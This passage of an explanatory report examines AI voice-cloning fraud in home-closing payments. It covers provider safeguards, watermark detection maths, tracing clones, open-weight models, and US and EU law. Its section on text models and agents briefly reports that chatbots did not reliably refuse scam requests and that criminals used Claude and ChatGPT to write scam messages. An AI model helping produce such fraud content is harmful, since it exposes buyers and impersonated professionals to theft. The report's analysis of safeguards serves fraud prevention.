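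A provider may learn more from patterns of use than from individual sentences. An account that clones the voices of several unrelated people in a day and generates one short message in each looks odd, whatever the messages contain. ElevenLabs combines automated systems with human reviewers and its own investigations. Its *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, treats a failed attempt to break the rules as a violation, so the company can ban a user even if it blocked the clone.

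There is little public evidence on how well these safeguards work. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED to ask how many attempts at unauthorised cloning each had detected, and how many it had caught only after the clone existed (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). In a statement in Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), ElevenLabs lists safeguards and claims a "comprehensive set" of them, but no answer to Hassan's questions about numbers has been published.

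Those numbers would help, but they would leave out clones that nobody noticed. A better measure would be a regular outside test in which researchers try to clone the voices of consenting volunteers without submitting that consent to the service, then publish how often each service stops them. Consumer Reports ran a small test like this with one voice.

### How a watermark works

An audio watermark is an inaudible pattern that a provider adds to the speech it generates. One neural network, the embedder, encodes a short string of bits as tiny changes to the finished audio. A second network, the detector, tries to read the bits from a recording. Developers train the two together, compressing the audio and adding noise before it reaches the detector, so that the pattern survives ordinary handling.

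Suppose the pattern has 32 bits. In speech without a watermark, the detector's reading of each bit is in effect a coin toss, so the false-positive rate is

false-positive rate = number of accepted patterns ÷ 2³²

If the detector accepts only a perfect match, it will wrongly flag about one unmarked recording in 4.3 billion. If it tolerates up to four wrong bits, it accepts 41,449 patterns, and the rate rises to about one in 104,000.

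Tolerating some bit errors is worthwhile on a phone line. If the call corrupts each bit with a probability of 10%, the strict detector recognises only about 3% of the marked recordings, while the tolerant one recognises about 79%. The tolerant detector would raise roughly ten false alarms in a million genuine calls. Even the best general detectors of synthetic speech would raise about a thousand, assuming the same false-alarm rate as on clean clips.

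In the 2025 study *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Wen and colleagues found that none of the watermarking schemes they tested withstood every distortion. Özer and colleagues found that same year that watermarks had the most trouble surviving compression by neural networks. This is a particular concern for telephone fraud because King expects internet calls to start using that kind of compression. Ordinary phone networks also discard the higher frequencies, so a watermark has to survive in the lower ones.

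A watermark detector recognises only the watermarks it was built for, so finding none is almost no evidence that speech is real, though finding one is strong evidence that it is synthetic. Resemble AI's *RFI Related to NIST AI Executive order* describes the company's own watermark and a separate detector for deepfakes in general, which makes sense because the watermark can't reveal a clone made with somebody else's software.

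ElevenLabs also supports C2PA, a standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin. This can help a journalist who receives an audio file, but it doesn't help a buyer on the phone, because a call transmits the sound without that information.

### Tracing a clone after the fraud

The fake call from President Joe Biden in January 2024 shows how a provider can respond after someone misuses a cloned voice. Thousands of New Hampshire voters heard his cloned voice telling them not to vote in a primary election. Bloomberg News obtained a recording on January 22 and ran it through ElevenLabs' public detection tool. By January 27, Fortune (2024) had reported that ElevenLabs had banned the account responsible. The account holder would have needed a credit card to use the cloning feature, but it wasn't clear whether the company had given the payment details to the state's investigators.

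That case was unusually easy because the call was a recording, many people received it, and the victim was famous. In the VanDoeselaar case, there is no known recording of the caller to run through a detection tool. An investigator who suspected a clone would have to ask each provider whether anyone had copied the loan officer's voice in May 2026.

Providers could answer police questions about a cloned voice only if they had kept suitable records. A useful log would link each clone to an account, a payment and the times when the customer generated speech. Police could then compare those times with the phone company's record of the call. Even without a record of the words, a clone made two days before the theft and used for four minutes during the call would be strong evidence.

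Consumer Reports recommends that companies make fraudulent audio traceable, but also that they protect privacy by minimising the data they hold and letting customers choose not to have it retained. These aims conflict if a company has to store every recording. They conflict less if it deletes the speech and keeps the account details, the times and a compact representation of the cloned voice, though that representation may count as biometric data. xAI offers its custom voices everywhere in the United States except Illinois, probably because of that state's voiceprint law.

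ElevenLabs has a form for people who believe someone has used their voice without permission, and reserves the right to disclose information to the police to prevent or respond to serious harm. When a closing fraud imitates a loan officer's voice, the officer is better placed than the buyer to complete the form, but he may not know which company to contact. A single reporting point that passed complaints to every large provider would help, much as the FBI's complaint centre saves victims from finding the right contact at the thief's bank.

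### Do open-weight models make all this pointless?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can avoid every safeguard described so far. No company can ban the user's account, record consent or keep logs for the police, and a capable user can disable a watermark. Sharma and colleagues report that recent open models achieve state-of-the-art quality on local machines. If criminals can clone voices equally well without the checks, the checks may only inconvenience honest customers.

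How far that is true depends on how many criminals would switch. The reduction in cloned calls is

reduction = c × s × (1 − d)

where c is the share of criminals' clones that come from commercial services, s is the share of those that safeguards stop, and d is the share of stopped criminals who get a clone elsewhere. If the three are 70%, 50% and 60%, cloned calls fall by 14%. If everyone who is stopped finds another tool, they don't fall at all.

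Nobody has good figures for any of the three. Brookman told the Senate, without giving a count, that criminals used commercially available tools instead of making their own in the vast majority of the cases he described, which ranged from voice scams to fake endorsements. NBC Miami notes that there is little research on the use of AI in voice scams. Commercial tools are probably overrepresented among known cases, because a provider can recognise its own audio, while a clone made on a private computer may never be traced.

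The Biden call is one of the few cases in which the cloning tool has been firmly identified. A magician made the recording for a political consultant using ElevenLabs, although other software was available. People often take the easiest option, which is the best argument for making voice models harder to misuse. This argument applies less to well-funded groups. If the accusations in the $129 million indictment are true, that gang could easily have paid someone to run a private model. In a 2025 study cited in Hassan's letters, security researchers at NCC Group found that even people with limited money and skill could assemble the tools for live cloning.

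Makers and distributors of open models can also help limit fraud. A developer can release a model with its watermark on by default, and many users will never change the setting. A website that hosts models can remove those advertised for impersonation, and a company that rents out computing power can close the accounts of customers who use it to run models for fraud. Search engines can refuse advertisements for impersonation tools. Brookman reports that a Google search for voice-impersonation tools returned several sponsored results.

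Phone companies can act regardless of which model made the voice, since the scammer still has to reach the victim by phone. The Associated Press reports that the Joint Economic Committee has pressed the large American carriers to do more against scam calls. Blocking calls that display a false number would make it harder to pose as a known title company, but it wouldn't stop a call from a genuine number that differs from the loan officer's in its last two digits.

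Together, the replies justify keeping the safeguards but not relying on them. The safeguards can deter people with little skill and leave evidence of those who try anyway, but a thief who gives up on cloning a voice may still make the call in his own.

### Models that write the emails and make the calls

Consent checks don't apply to a voice that isn't copied from anyone. OpenAI lets all customers of its API create a new voice from a written description, without a recording of a speaker. This is reasonable, since nobody's identity is at stake. But an invented voice is as dangerous as a clone when a buyer has never spoken to her escrow officer, because she will accept any plausible voice.

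Text models can help fraudsters at an earlier stage. Brookman cites research in which generative AI cut the cost of a personalised phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents. At those prices, writing to 10,000 title agents costs $1,200 instead of $46,000. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026) cites tests in which mainstream chatbots didn't reliably refuse requests for scam content. As with voice scripts, it is hard to refuse the right requests because scam messages can consist of normal sentences, such as "Please find our updated wire instructions attached."

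The companies that make these models publish reports on some of the misuse they find. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a Telegram chatbot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude for writing convincing romance scam messages. OpenAI's report of October 2025 described scam operations that used ChatGPT for translation and to write messages. OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to commit them.

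These reports are good evidence that criminals use the models for fraud but poor evidence of how much, because each company chooses which cases to publish and can report only what it has detected. Neither example was a diverted closing payment. A ban on fraud in a company's terms of service is even weaker evidence of how much fraud occurs. In December 2025 letters to AI companies, posted on the Joint Economic Committee's website, Senators Hassan and Josh Hawley praised Anthropic's ban but also described how scammers were using generative AI.

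An AI agent can hold the phone conversation itself by transcribing what the victim says, choosing a reply and speaking it. This gives the provider more information for detecting fraud than a short voice clip does, because the agent's instructions have to include its purpose and probably the account details, and the provider's systems process both sides of the call. A sensible first check would be for instructions to pose as a named person at a named company. Mentions of payments and deadlines are not enough to identify fraud, since a lender's legitimate agent will make them too.

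Winters cites a consultancy's forecast that AI will cut the cost of running a scam by 90% or more over the next few years. This would matter most for frauds that need thousands of calls to find one victim. In closing fraud, the thief has usually already chosen the buyer, and paying someone to make one call costs little compared with the amount that could be stolen. AI agents are more likely to change the earlier work of reading hacked mailboxes to find sales that are about to close.

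### What American law requires of the toolmaker

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection regulator, has had a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies since April 2024. A thief who poses as a title company or as a loan officer at a real lender breaks this rule. But the rule is aimed at the impostor, and it is unlikely to deter someone who has already committed a more serious crime.

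In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to cover the impersonation of individuals. It also considered holding companies liable for providing products that they knew, or had reason to know, customers were using for impersonation. This would have covered a voice service that ignored repeated warnings. The FTC does not appear to have finalized the extension.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose software could generate unlimited product reviews. The FTC had brought the case in 2024 on the theory that Rytr was supplying others with the means to deceive. Winters's organisation, the Consumer Federation, called the reversal a corporate pardon. The case concerned written reviews, but a complaint against a voice company for its customers' frauds might need a similar theory.

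The Consumer Federation's complaint about Speechify relies mainly on the FTC's older power to stop unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Closing fraud fits the requirement that the injury be hard to avoid, because a home buyer can't control whether a service she has never heard of clones her loan officer's voice. Speechify's best answer would be to point to its benefits, since the complaint acknowledges that its founder started the company to help people with dyslexia. But reading text aloud doesn't require copying a third person's voice without consent, so a proper check would preserve most of that benefit.

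Speechify could also invoke Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, by arguing that the customer supplied both the voice sample and the words. The Consumer Federation replies that Speechify is at least partly responsible for the content because its own system creates the speech. That reply is persuasive, since the audio didn't exist until Speechify's model generated it, but courts have had few chances to decide how the law applies to generative AI.

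Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, can apply to a company that distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices without authorisation. A general voice service would argue that this isn't its primary purpose. The complaint also relies on digital-forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington, which apply more naturally to the person who makes the fake than to the company that supplied the tool.

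In the lawsuit that has advanced furthest against any of the six tested companies, two voice actors accuse Lovo of selling clones of their voices without permission. In July 2025 Judge Oetken, who also heard New York's case against Citibank, dismissed parts of the suit but let claims under New York's privacy and consumer laws proceed. The actors know whose product copied them, but a defrauded home buyer would first have to find out which company's software the thief used. She would then have to show that the company owed her a duty of care and that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented her loss. Without a log or a watermark, she probably couldn't identify the company.

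### Robocalls and the European marking duty

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone networks, ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Such calls remain legal with the recipient's prior consent, although NBC Miami describes the ruling as a ban. The commission fined the consultant behind the Biden call $6 million, and a phone company that had carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. The maker of the voice software paid nothing. The ruling is most useful against mass calls, because a single call to a buyer in the week of her closing is much less likely to come to the regulator's attention.

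Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide audio-generating systems to mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. The Act's exemption for much open-source software doesn't cover this duty, so publishing a model's files doesn't by itself exempt a developer. The duty was originally set to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027, so the date for an older product depends on the amendment that lawmakers adopted.

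A company that sells the same model worldwide may find it simplest to mark all its audio, which would give American buyers some of the benefit. The mark would be inaudible, so it could warn a buyer only if her phone or its network checked for it during the call, which the law does not require.
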